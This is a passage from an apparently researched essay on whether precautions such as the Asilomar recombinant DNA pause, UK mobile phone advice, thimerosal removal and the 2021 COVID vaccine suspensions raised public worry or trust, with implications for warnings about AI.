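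### How the fear faded

Scientists changed their minds as evidence came in. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. In February 1978 Berg wrote in a draft of a new letter that more than 250 studies had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". He never published it, because the pressure for legislation was already easing. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and again in January 1980, when it put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern. A year later it made the guidelines voluntary.

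The absence of accidents before 1979 was weak evidence that the research was safe, because strict containment might have prevented them. The record after 1979 is much stronger evidence. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) reported "literally millions of experiments" in twenty years without incident, most of them under light rules or none. They accepted that those who had seen no risk in the research had been right.

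The warning about laboratory bacteria was thus a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it embarrassed the scientists who issued it less than one might expect. They had written in their 1975 statement that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected, and that the rules should change if so. The NIH was therefore following their original proposal when it loosened the rules. OpenAI's doubts about GPT-2, by contrast, did not become part of any formal procedure.

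### Was it worth it?

Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organise Asilomar, argued in 1995 that scientists benefited from being open and careful. The public debate produced a consensus for a measured approach, Congress passed no restrictive law, and officials adopted rules they could loosen quickly. Baltimore said for the fiftieth anniversary that things "would have been a lot worse" otherwise.

This verdict rests mainly on the order of events. The pause held, the bills failed and the research flourished, but there is no comparable field in which scientists kept quiet, so nobody knows what would have happened without the letter. The claim that the pause earned public trust is the weakest part, because sixteen bills and a city moratorium suggest that many politicians did not trust scientists to regulate themselves. Berg was also much less positive at the time. In 1977 he wrote to a senator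 that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and he told a television interviewer who asked about regrets that he did not know what he would do if he had it to do over again.

The pause may still have made biologists unusually believable when they said in 1978 that the danger had been exaggerated. By stopping their own work in 1974, they had shown that they would speak up about a risk even when it hurt them. Their credibility would help explain why legislators' fear faded so quickly, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

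Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. The lack of any harm supported his view, as did the years that Berg and others spent at hearings instead of doing research. But he had already turned against the pause by the Asilomar meeting in February 1975, when there was little new evidence, and Singer asked him there what had changed in the past six months. Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge the meeting by the later absence of accidents, since nobody there could have known about it. That is a good defence of the decision, but it does not answer Watson's complaint that the warning frightened people. Events in Cambridge and Congress largely support that complaint.

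There is less evidence of the lasting damage he feared. In October 1980 Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded to exploit gene splicing, sold shares to the public for the first time, and their price immediately doubled. On the same day, Berg learned that he had won a Nobel Prize.

### Who got to decide

Some historians criticize the way scientists kept control of the response more than the warning itself. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that participants at Asilomar accepted rules because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the meeting as a public performance of responsibility, in which scientists announced their own restraint before anyone else could impose it. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this approach may win public acquiescence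 in the short run but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

There is good evidence that scientists kept the decision to themselves. The organisers chose the participants, nearly all of whom were scientists. Science for the People asked for public participation in an open letter, which the meeting never formally discussed. Capron told the scientists they were "not competent" to weigh the risks against the benefits, because that was a decision for society. Cobb also reports that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg had discovered that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly taken out a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks if this had come out at the time, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly.

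The scientists' wish to avoid regulation makes the rules they agreed to at Asilomar weaker evidence that they feared their experiments. That wish explains the 1974 letter much less well, because few politicians were thinking about recombinant DNA until the biologists drew attention to it.

Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to check. Berg and Singer noted in 1995 that prominent chefs opposed genetically modified food and that leaders from 80 faiths and denominations opposed patents on human genes. But they blamed this opposition on scientific illiteracy and a clash of beliefs, and people could have objected to both for reasons unrelated to the 1975 meeting.

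### Why this pause held

Unlike most people who signed the 2023 pause letter, the biologists were stopping their own work. Their 1974 letter asked for much less than a halt to genetics, and it made clear which experiments to put off, so researchers could carry on with the rest.

The pause lasted about seven months and had an agreed way to end, because the letter that began it also called for a meeting to review it. That meeting could settle the matter with a vote because it had one fairly narrow question to answer. About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the meeting's anniversary and discussed bioweapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and many other topics. They produced 27 statements, each needing support from only about a tenth of the participants.

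The field was also small and depended on public money. Once the NIH had issued its guidelines, it could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them. Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, and thinks it is already too late to do much to restrict AI.

Even in biology, compliance became less reliable as the potential rewards grew. In early 1977, two researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone valuable genes used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. One of them, Axel Ullrich, had copied the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. He seems to have misunderstood the rules, and he destroyed the bacteria that March, but the public learned of the breach only when *Science* reported it in September. Cook-Deegan compares the original moratorium to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution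 flag, and doubts that scientists would have accepted a permanent limit on the pace of their research.

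## Precautionary advice about mobile phones

There are no polls to show whether the gene-splicing precaution itself frightened people, but psychologists have run controlled experiments on precautions about mobile phones. They gave some people a text that mentioned a precaution, gave others the same text without it, and asked everyone how threatened they felt. On average, mentioning the precaution made people slightly more worried, but the effect did not appear in some experiments.

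### The Stewart report

In April 1999 Britain's public health minister, Tessa Jowell, ordered an independent review of phone safety. She said there was no consistent evidence of a risk to health, but that it would be wrong to ignore the public's continuing concern (Timotijevic and Barnett, *Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications*, 2006). The resulting report, *Mobile Phones and Health* (2000) by the Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones, is usually called the Stewart report after the group's chairman, Sir William Stewart.

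Britain then had about 25 million mobile phones, nearly one for every two people. Phones and their masts give off radio waves, which can slightly heat the body. The group concluded that, on the balance of evidence, exposure below the existing limits did not harm health. But there were signs of biological effects below those limits, few people had used phones for long, and some people might be unusually sensitive. The group could not call phones completely safe, so it recommended precaution until better evidence was available.

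The Stewart report asked the government to adopt international limits that were about five times stricter for the public, while noting that nobody had given detailed scientific evidence for the extra margin. The public's exposure from large masts was already typically hundreds or thousands of times below the old limits, so the new limits would have changed very little near those masts. Stewart said there was no evidence of a risk to children, but that they might be more vulnerable if phones had unrecognised effects. The Independent quoted him as saying that "widespread use by children for non-essential calls should be discouraged". The Department of Health put similar advice in a leaflet, which also told people to keep calls short and to compare how much radio energy different handsets deposit in the body.

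The government welcomed these steps as "measures to reduce public concern". People who resign from AI companies or sign open letters usually hope to increase concern, so a rise in worry that would count as a failure for the phone advice would count as a success for them.

### The first experiments

In 2004 the sociologist Adam Burgess argued that official precautions feed public worry, because people reason that there is no smoke without fire. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions really have this effect. In October 2003 they recruited 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria. Everyone read that there was a debate about the risks of "electrosmog", a popular name for radiation from phones and masts, and that an international commission considered the current limits adequate. One group read about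 no precaution. Each of the others also read about one of these:

- The commission recommended keeping exposure from phones as low as possible.
- Many local communities wanted no masts near nurseries, schools or hospitals.
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend a lot of time.

Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog on a scale from 1 to 7. All three precaution groups gave higher average ratings than the group that read about no precaution, although the difference was only marginally significant for the first precaution. Wiedemann and Schütz gave no effect size, but their statistics imply that the precaution texts accounted for about 5% of the variation in the ratings.

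Half of the texts also included a sentence saying that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. The sentence made no measurable difference, although uncertainty is the usual reason for taking precautions.

The second experiment, in March 2004, had only 84 participants. This time the precaution was that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. Perceived risk did not clearly change, but people who read about the precaution had less trust that public health was protected. The published figures imply that their trust was lower by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread), which would be a fairly large effect. But Wiedemann and Schütz tested three outcomes, and after a strict correction for this the result would fall just short of statistical significance. Some participants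 may also have learned mainly that residents did not yet have a say.

The question also did not quite measure trust in the messenger, because a person can think officials are honest and competent and still doubt that the public is safe.

*The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar experiment with 639 people at two Swiss universities. Precautions again raised concern without increasing trust.

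### How large the effect is

The largest test, *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013), only partly supported the idea that precautions raise perceived risk. The participants were 3,902 social science and humanities students in Australia, Brazil, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Results differed between countries, and the effects were smaller and less often significant than in earlier studies. But the study also did not support the officials' expectation that precautions would reassure people.

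*A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) combined evidence from 14 studies of precautionary information. On average, this information raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and of masts by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24). If you picked at random one person who had read about a precaution and one who had not, there would be about a 55% chance that the first was more worried.

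The effect is so small that the differences between the nine countries may be partly due to chance. Each country had about 430 students on average, divided among five versions of the precautionary information, or fewer than 90 per version. Comparisons between groups of that size would usually fail to detect an effect of 0.16, even if it were the same in every country.

Wiedemann co-wrote the first experiments, the nine-country study and the review, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests. Part of the effect may also come simply from making people think about the subject for longer. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses* mentions an experiment in which people tended to feel more at risk after reading any brochure about phone radiation, even one about technical matters. The Innsbruck experiments cannot rule out this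 explanation, because their precaution texts were a sentence longer than the basic text.

### What British people made of the advice

*Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)* was a national survey of 1,742 people about the leaflets that followed the Stewart report. Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues report in *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones* that only 15% had come across the leaflet about phones and 10% the one about masts. Those who knew of the leaflets were generally more concerned, but people are also more likely to pick up a leaflet about something that already worries them.

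Barnett and colleagues then sent questionnaires to 173 people in the South of England and the Midlands. Between 50% and 60% said that each piece of advice slightly or greatly increased their concern. The study had no comparison group without the advice, and people cannot always judge what has changed their minds. Those who said the advice increased their concern were not clearly more worried about phones than those who said it reassured them.

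In Timotijevic and Barnett's focus groups in London and Brighton, hardly anyone knew the government had a precautionary policy, and many did not believe it when they were told. They pointed out that masts were still going up, and they suspected the government of siding with the phone companies, which had paid it billions for licences. One man thought it "quite contradictory" to say there was no evidence of risk and then recommend caution.

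People who had protested against masts took the advice as confirmation of their concerns. "It makes me think that we're right, then, with our concerns," one said. Some people who had not been concerned found it reassuring that the government was saying anything at all. Others thought officials were protecting themselves from blame in case phones turned out to be harmful. Timotijevic and Barnett found only limited support for the idea that precaution increases concern, and no sign that hearing about it made unconcerned people concerned. Some participants did say that being invited to a focus group on the subject worried them.

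### Why worry can rise without trust

The usual explanation is that people take a precaution as a sign of possible danger, because officials presumably know more than the public and may be acting on that knowledge. The worked example at the start uses the same reasoning.

The experiments show that precautions can raise worry, but they do not show that people reason in this way, and one result counts against it. Barnett and colleagues told some respondents that the government had acted because of scientific uncertainty, and others that it had acted because the public was concerned. A careful observer should learn much less about the danger from a precaution meant only to calm people. Yet the stated reason made no significant difference to worry, perceived risk or attitudes to precaution. With 173 respondents, the study could have missed a modest difference, but people may also take a precaution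 as a sign of danger without asking why anyone took it.

Trust is different because people also judge the authority behind a precaution, and they can interpret its motives in several ways. In Innsbruck, participants read that the current limits were adequate and then that somebody wanted more protection. One reader could conclude that the limits were inadequate, and so worry more and trust official assurances less. Another could decide that officials were protecting themselves, and trust them less without changing their mind about phones. A third could approve of the officials' caution. The focus groups included all three kinds of people, so average trust could stay the same even while some people's trust rose and others' fell.

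If the apparent contradiction were the main problem, a better explanation should help. *Improving precautionary communication in the EMF field* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, 2016) tested this with 1,717 people in Australia. Some participants were told that the advice was for anyone who was concerned, and others were told why the measures reduced exposure. The first explanation had no effect on perceived risk. The second made people think phones were more dangerous for anyone who did not take the precautions.

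Böhmert's dissertation, *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (2018), which includes this experiment, also examined whether the advice had further effects. The advice did not make people more anxious at the time, or more likely to report symptoms when they thought a wireless antenna was switched on. Böhmert concluded that the rise in perceived risk was too small to have such effects. People can evidently rate a danger slightly higher without being more troubled by it. For AI, a similar result would mean a change in risk perception with little change in salience.

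### Advice people can act on

A more recent experiment found less effect on worry. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,040 people in Germany and 1,129 in Greece in the spring of 2024, after registering their hypotheses. Participants read one of three texts about phone radiation. The basic text said there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits, although some uncertainties remained. The second added advice on reducing personal exposure, and the third also explained how precaution differs from preventing a known harm. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

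| Text | Worry about phones and masts | Danger of phones if you take no precautions | Trust in radiation authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 3.31 | 3.90 | 4.44 |
| With advice | 3.44 | 4.26 | 4.42 |
| With advice and explanation | 3.61 | 4.34 | 4.37 |

The advice alone did not significantly raise worry or lower trust. It did make people rate phones as 0.27 standard deviations more dangerous for those who take no precautions, though asking that question suggests that precautions matter. Adding the explanation, which was meant to reassure people, left them 0.19 standard deviations more worried than the basic text did.

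Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that authorities can give simple advice without causing concern. They may be right, but the gap between 3.31 and 3.44 is about 0.08 standard deviations, and the true effect could easily be twice as large, which would match the earlier average. People who received advice also found the text more consistent, which is some evidence against the theory that precaution worries people because it seems contradictory.

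The kind of precaution may matter more. Many earlier studies described steps institutions had taken, such as tightening limits, while this one described steps people could take themselves, which made them feel more able to reduce their exposure. No experiment in this group compared the two kinds directly, so this explanation is a guess.

Greeks were more worried than Germans, by more than a standard deviation, and trusted the authorities less. Greece also has stricter limits, which may have caused the worry, but worried voters may equally have demanded strict limits. The main effects of the texts on perceived risk appeared in both countries, so low trust did not stop people from responding to precautionary information.

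### How far this carries over to AI

The phone experiments make it less likely that precautions directly reduce belief in a danger. When precautions clearly changed perceived risk, they raised it. But participants answered within minutes of reading a text, so the experiments cannot show whether people become harder to alarm after years in which nothing happens.

They may also explain why polls about AI so rarely show a clear effect. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 45% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. If worry follows a bell curve and a precaution raised everyone's worry by 0.16 standard deviations, about 51% would be concerned. But if only 15% of people heard about the precaution, as with the phone leaflet, the total would rise by only about one point, too little for a poll of that size to detect. The resignations and open letters reached more people than the leaflet,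 but polls could still have missed a real effect.

The phone advice came from governments, local authorities and expert bodies. The focus groups suspected some of them of financial motives, but none was selling the product it warned about, as an AI company does. People have more reason to suspect an AI company of self-interest, but a company that withholds a model may also give up far more than a government that issues a leaflet. The phone experiments cannot show which difference matters more.

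The danger from phones was also easier to imagine. People already knew that some kinds of radiation cause illness, so a precaution only had to make illness from phones seem more likely. When a company withholds an AI model, people may think of hackers or fraud rather than extinction. They also can't do much about a frontier model themselves, so the studies of institutional precautions are probably a better guide to AI than the 2026 experiment.

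The randomised AI studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Field tested headlines and arguments, not precautions. To test a precaution, researchers could describe the same AI model to all participants, tell a random half that its developer had withheld it, and ask separately how dangerous the model is and how honest the developer is. They could also vary whether a company or a government made the decision, which would show how much suspicion of self-interest affects the answers.

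## Suspended and reformulated vaccines

In the phone experiments, people rated a danger minutes after reading about a precaution. With vaccines, health authorities took real precautions that millions of people saw, and in one case pollsters were already asking about the vaccine when the news broke. Scientists later studied the dangers, so we can check whether people's fears matched the evidence.

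### Mercury in childhood vaccines

Thimerosal is a preservative that is about half ethylmercury by weight. Manufacturers had used it in some vaccines since the 1930s to kill bacteria. In 1997 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to measure the mercury in the products it regulates and publish the results. The FDA calculated that some babies could receive up to 187.5 micrograms of ethylmercury from vaccines in their first six months (Gross 2009, *A Broken Trust*). This exceeded one of the federal guidelines for methylmercury, a related compound that builds up in fish. There was no guideline for ethylmercury itself, and nobody knew what dose was safe for a developing brain.

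In July 1999 the US Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics responded with a joint statement, CDC's *Thimerosal in Vaccines*. They reported no evidence of harm from the amounts children were receiving, and wrote that the danger of leaving children unvaccinated far outweighed the "unknown and probably much smaller risk, if any" from thimerosal. But they wanted manufacturers to remove it as soon as possible "because any potential risk is of concern". In the meantime, doctors could postpone the hepatitis B vaccine that newborns usually received, unless the mother was infected or hadn't been tested.

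Neal Halsey, who directed the Institute for Vaccine Safety at Johns Hopkins University, had urged the removal of thimerosal, partly to maintain public confidence. He hoped a fast response would show the government's "commitment to provide the safest vaccines possible". By March 2001 manufacturers had taken thimerosal out of the routine childhood vaccines, though some flu vaccines still contained it.

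The evidence came in more slowly. In 2001 a panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, could neither accept nor reject a link between thimerosal and autism. A 2003 study of more than 140,000 children found no link. In 2004 the panel reviewed over 200 studies and unanimously found no evidence that thimerosal caused autism. Researchers also learned that the body clears ethylmercury much faster than methylmercury. As far as anyone can tell, the authorities had acted against a danger that did not exist.

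### What followed the removal

The best-measured effect was on the hepatitis B vaccine. Lin, Kleinman and colleagues (2006), in *Variation in hepatitis B immunization coverage rates associated with provider practices*, studied 80,301 children in five large American medical groups. In two of the groups, the share of babies vaccinated in their first week fell from about 90% to 13% after the joint statement. A thimerosal-free version arrived in mid-September 1999 and the authorities asked hospitals to resume the early dose, but only 9% to 11% of babies born in the last three months of the year got it.

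Children born in those two groups during the suspension were also more likely to lack the full course at age two, by 6 percentage points in one group and 9 in the other. Full-course coverage did not fall this way in the other three groups, where fewer newborns had been getting the vaccine or doctors had delayed it less. So the temporary precaution continued after the reason for it was gone, mainly because doctors had rearranged their schedules.

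Lin and colleagues found no consistent change in coverage for other childhood vaccines, which suggests that parents did not turn against vaccination in general. But the study included only children who had received at least one polio vaccination, so it left out families who refused every vaccine.

It is harder to say how public belief changed, because no pollster seems to have asked Americans about thimerosal both before and after the statement. The anthropologist Sharon Kaufman told Gross that the pediatricians' explanation had "fueled public fears" instead of reassuring parents. Some months after the statement, two founders of a parents' campaign and their co-authors submitted a speculative paper arguing that autism was a form of mercury poisoning. By June 2007 the parents of nearly 5,000 children with autism had sought compensation for vaccine injuries, and in 2009 about one in four Americans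 still thought vaccines caused autism.

The precaution can't be the only cause of this. Doctors were diagnosing autism far more often, and children were receiving many more vaccines than in the 1980s. The British doctor Andrew Wakefield had also blamed autism on the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which never contained thimerosal. That scare began in Britain with Wakefield's press conference, not an official precaution, and in 2002 one in four parents there told pollsters that the evidence supported a link. The British and American poll questions were different, but fear of vaccines could evidently become common without officials removing anything.

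### How the removal became an argument

In 2005 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., later the US health secretary, published an article accusing officials of hiding evidence that mercury in vaccines might have caused autism in thousands of children. People who already suspect a cover-up can take the removal of the mercury as a tacit admission. The authorities had given a different explanation in 1999, but it was awkward because they called the vaccines safe and also wanted them changed. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history, describes the decision as sending mixed messages.

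In July 2025 Kennedy, by then health secretary, ordered thimerosal removed from all American flu vaccines. His advisory committee had recommended this by five votes to one, with one abstention, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *HHS Adopts ACIP Recommendation to Remove Thimerosal from All U.S. Influenza Vaccines* (2025). Kennedy's department said the change was "fulfilling the 1999 pledge", in an announcement quoted by Medical Economics (2025). Kennedy called it "a long-overdue promise" to protect vulnerable people from unnecessary mercury, as Becker's Hospital Review's *RFK Jr. greenlights removal of preservative in flu shots* reports.

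Officials in 1999 promised to remove thimerosal despite finding no harm, and later research gave them less reason to do so. The word "promise" wrongly suggests that they had identified a danger and failed to deal with it. ConsultantLive's *HHS Secretary RFK Jr. Removes Thimerosal Preservative from Flu Vaccines* (2025) quotes the committee's one dissenter, Cody Meissner, as saying that flu was a far greater risk than the "non-existent—as far as we know—risk from thimerosal". Kennedy had been hostile to vaccines for twenty years and might well have acted without the 1999 statement, but it allowed him to present the ban as settled policy.

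### Two pauses in 2021

In March 2021 European regulators were investigating blood clots in people who had received the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. They knew of 30 cases among about 5 million recipients, which the European Medicines Agency said was no more than one would expect in the general population. The World Health Organization recommended continuing to use the vaccine, but 17 European Union countries had suspended it by 16 March. Spain's health minister said they were acting "in the interest of caution" because the cases, though very few, were very significant.

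On 18 March the European agency concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed using the vaccine within days, though Denmark and Norway did not. In April many of the others restricted it to older people because researchers had linked it to a very rare and sometimes fatal combination of blood clots and low platelets.

In the United States, a similar problem led the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to recommend on 13 April that doctors pause use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine while the agencies investigated six cases of clots in women. They lifted the pause on 23 April, after a safety review.

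### The paused vaccines

Confidence in both vaccines fell quickly. The European figures in the table come from YouGov's *Perceived safety drops substantially in France, Germany, Spain and Italy*.

| Country | Did it suspend the AstraZeneca vaccine? | Called it safe in late February | Called it safe in mid-March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Yes | 59% | 38% |
| Italy | Yes | 54% | 36% |
| Germany | Yes | 43% | 32% |
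| France | Yes | 33% | 23% |
| Britain | No | 81% | 77% |

The second survey ran from 12 to 18 March, so some people answered before their country suspended the vaccine, and the full drop may have been larger. YouGov attributed the drop to the suspensions, but people were also hearing about the clots themselves. The British heard the same news and their confidence barely changed, which suggests that the suspensions were an important cause. Britain was an unusual case, though. YouGov's earlier survey had found the vaccine gaining trust there while it struggled to gain it on the continent, where a German newspaper had wrongly reported that it hardly worked in people over 65.

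YouGov was in the middle of interviewing 1,500 adults when the United States announced its pause, which created something close to an experiment. Of those who answered before the announcement, 52% called the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe, compared with 37% of those who answered afterwards. The two groups rated the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines about the same, so the gap probably wasn't due to other differences between early and late respondents. By mid-May, according to YouGov, the figure had recovered to 45%, seven points below its level before the pause.

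Even this result doesn't isolate the effect of the pause, because most Americans learned of the clots and the pause together. Some of the 15-point drop would presumably have happened even if the authorities had announced the six cases and let vaccination continue.

### Other vaccines

People seem to have distinguished between brands. Ratings of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines did not change in YouGov's European survey or its American one. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* describes research by Deiana and colleagues which found that the suspension in Italy led people to switch to Pfizer. The switch was larger in regions where people had searched more for side effects online.

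It is less clear whether the pauses made people less willing to be vaccinated at all. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) compared the 17 countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine with 11 that did not, using answers from 35,390 unvaccinated people. People counted as hesitant if they said they were unlikely to take a COVID-19 vaccine when offered one. After the suspensions, hesitancy rose by about 5 percentage points more in the suspending countries (95% confidence interval 3 to 8). Comparing the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as news that reached all of Europe.

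Respondents came through Facebook advertisements and links shared by friends, so the sample was not representative. Agosti and colleagues also could not tell which vaccine people had in mind. Someone who trusted Pfizer but expected to be offered AstraZeneca might have answered "unlikely" without doubting vaccines in general.

Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, used the same method to study how many people actually got vaccinated. They compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with 9 that did not, from January to early May 2021. The share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine was half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

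The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jain and Lorgelly's figures imply a margin of error of about six points, so their study could have missed an effect as large as the one Agosti and colleagues found. Vaccines were also scarce that spring, and when more people want a vaccine than can get one, some can lose interest without reducing the number of doses given. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply, but this may not have fully removed the problem.

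In the United States, the evidence leans towards the Johnson & Johnson pause having had little or no effect on vaccination overall. The COVID States Project (2021) interviewed some of the same people before and after the pause and considered major negative effects on attitudes very unlikely. Its follow-up analysis, *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause*, found no evidence of a change in intentions. *KFF COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor* (Hamel, Lopes and colleagues, 2021) reported that the share of adults who were vaccinated or wanted to be as soon as possible rose from 61% in March to 64% in April.

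But Hamel and colleagues found that, among people who weren't ready to be vaccinated right away, the share concerned about serious side effects rose from 70% to 81% in a month. Some of this increase may be because the least worried people had left that group by getting vaccinated. When asked directly, 7% of unvaccinated adults said the news had made them less likely to want any COVID-19 vaccine.

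Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) report a much larger number in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*. In their survey, 43% of unvaccinated people said information about the pause made them less willing to get a Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. They had just read a description of the clots, and someone who had never planned to get vaccinated could still answer "less willing". The 43% therefore reflects reactions to being reminded of the clots more than how many people changed their plans.

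### Did acting early protect trust?

Health authorities usually defend such precautions by saying that people will trust a system that visibly responds to warning signs. Halsey argued this in 1999. In May 2021 the White House's coronavirus coordinator, Jeffrey Zients, went further and said that confidence in the vaccines had increased after the Johnson & Johnson pause. Jacobson (2021), in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?*, checked his claim against the polls and rated it half true.

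Most Americans approved of the pause, but people can approve of a decision without trusting the decision-makers any more than before. In an Axios/Ipsos poll that Jacobson cites, 91% of Americans had heard of the pause, and 88% of those thought it was a responsible decision. The de Beaumont Foundation, which promotes public health, treated a similar poll of its own as proof that Americans saw the safety system working.

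Salmon and colleagues came closest to testing the defence. They asked over 34,000 Americans whether the pause had changed their trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety, and separately whether they trusted the CDC.

| Effect of the pause on trust in safety monitoring | Everyone | People who trusted the CDC | People who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust | 34% | 47% | 19% |
| Less trust | about 26% | 13% | 52% |

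On average the defence only just holds up, and reactions depended on prior trust in the CDC. Most people who already trusted the CDC either took the pause as a sign of competence or did not change their minds. About half of those who distrusted it took the pause as another reason to distrust it. A precaution may therefore do least for trust among the people an authority most needs to win over. However, these findings rely on people's own reports of how their minds changed. The researchers recruited participants when they landed on dead web addresses, and only about 5% of those who saw the invitation took part.

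If the same is true of AI, withholding a model would mainly impress people who already think well of the company, and most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The European evidence on trust is hard to use because Agosti and colleagues report it inconsistently. They write that trust in governments, drug companies and health systems reached its lowest point a few days before the suspensions, then levelled off or rose slightly. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that trust in governments and drug companies fell faster after the suspensions.

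A proper test would need a comparison with an authority that saw the same warning signs, did nothing, and later had to admit it, but none of these studies has one. Britain comes nearest, since its regulator carried on with the AstraZeneca vaccine and the public stayed confident in it. So a pause is not always necessary to keep confidence in a vaccine, at least in the short run. But the regulator had also published what it knew about the clots, so it wasn't concealing the risk.

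The FDA could not have withheld its findings on thimerosal, because Congress had ordered it to publish them. The authorities could have published the figures without changing the vaccines, but people might then have said that officials knew babies were getting too much mercury and did nothing. Nobody knows whether that would have frightened parents less than changing the vaccines did.

### Persuading people and informing them

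People became more afraid of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which had a rare but real side effect. They also became afraid of thimerosal, which had no known harmful effect, although it is less certain how much of that fear came from the precaution. A precaution can evidently persuade people whether or not the danger is real, so a rise in fear afterward is hardly any evidence that the danger exists.

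People who warn about AI can easily confuse whether an action persuades the public with whether the warning behind it is right. If polls had shown belief in extinction jumping after Jacob Coxon's resignation, his supporters could fairly have called the resignation effective, but they would have been no closer to showing that he was right. Likewise, their critics can't use the fall in Americans' worry about extinction between 2023 and 2024 to show that AI became safer.

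Informing people is harder than persuading them, because their beliefs have to end up close to the truth. The clots mainly affected women under 50, so accurate information should have worried young women much more than older men. In SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, among women aged 18 to 48 who wanted to be vaccinated, willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 46% to 17% in a week, but willingness fell about as much among men and in every age group. Salmon and colleagues found that only 12% of people who named clots as the reason for the pause connected them mainly with women. Hamel and colleagues did find that 21% of unvaccinated women were confident in the vaccine, compared with 32% of unvaccinated men, so some people had learned that the risk was greater for women.

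A precaution is also weaker evidence about the size of a danger than people may assume. Suppose a regulator suspends any product that has at least a 2% chance of being seriously harmful. Someone who knows this rule should conclude from a suspension only that the chance is at least 2%. Someone who assumes the regulator must be sure might put it at 90%. Both have become more worried, and they would give the same answer in a poll that measured only whether people are concerned.

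This matters for AI because even a small chance of extinction could justify a drastic precaution. A researcher who thinks the chance is 5% might reasonably resign or call for a pause, and onlookers might conclude that the researcher expects everyone to die. To avoid misleading them, people who take such precautions would have to say how likely they think the danger is and what evidence would change their minds.

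Telling people that a risk is probably small may not stop a precaution from feeding exaggerated fears. The authorities wrote in 1999 that the risk from thimerosal was probably very small, if there was one at all, and large studies, including one of 140,000 children, later supported them. Opponents of vaccines still found the precaution useful 25 years later. An exaggerated fear of AI could last even longer, because researchers cannot measure the chance of extinction with a similar study.

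## The Year 2000 bug and repeated false alarms

Scientists could test the fear of thimerosal by studying children who had already received it. The fear of the Year 2000 bug is harder to judge because the people who held it repaired most of the computers that might have shown whether they were right.

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so "99" meant 1999. On 1 January 2000, they could read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate anything that depended on the date, or stop working.

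### The repairs and the quiet night

Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000) reports that John Koskinen, who led the American government's Y2K effort, estimated that half of the $200 billion was spent in the United States. Slate puts the worldwide total at $300 billion to $500 billion. People feared power cuts, air traffic control failures and lost bank records, and a few expected civilisation to collapse.

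Very little of the predicted disruption happened. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists dozens of reported failures, most of them brief or comic. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that appeared to be a hundred years overdue. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the most serious British case, a computer system in nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them got wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further testing.

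### Did the repairs work, or was the danger exaggerated?

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on the bug was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had publicly doubted the danger in 1999. His best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Year 2000 body met for the first time in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy for five weeks around the new year, but Italy had no serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few problems.

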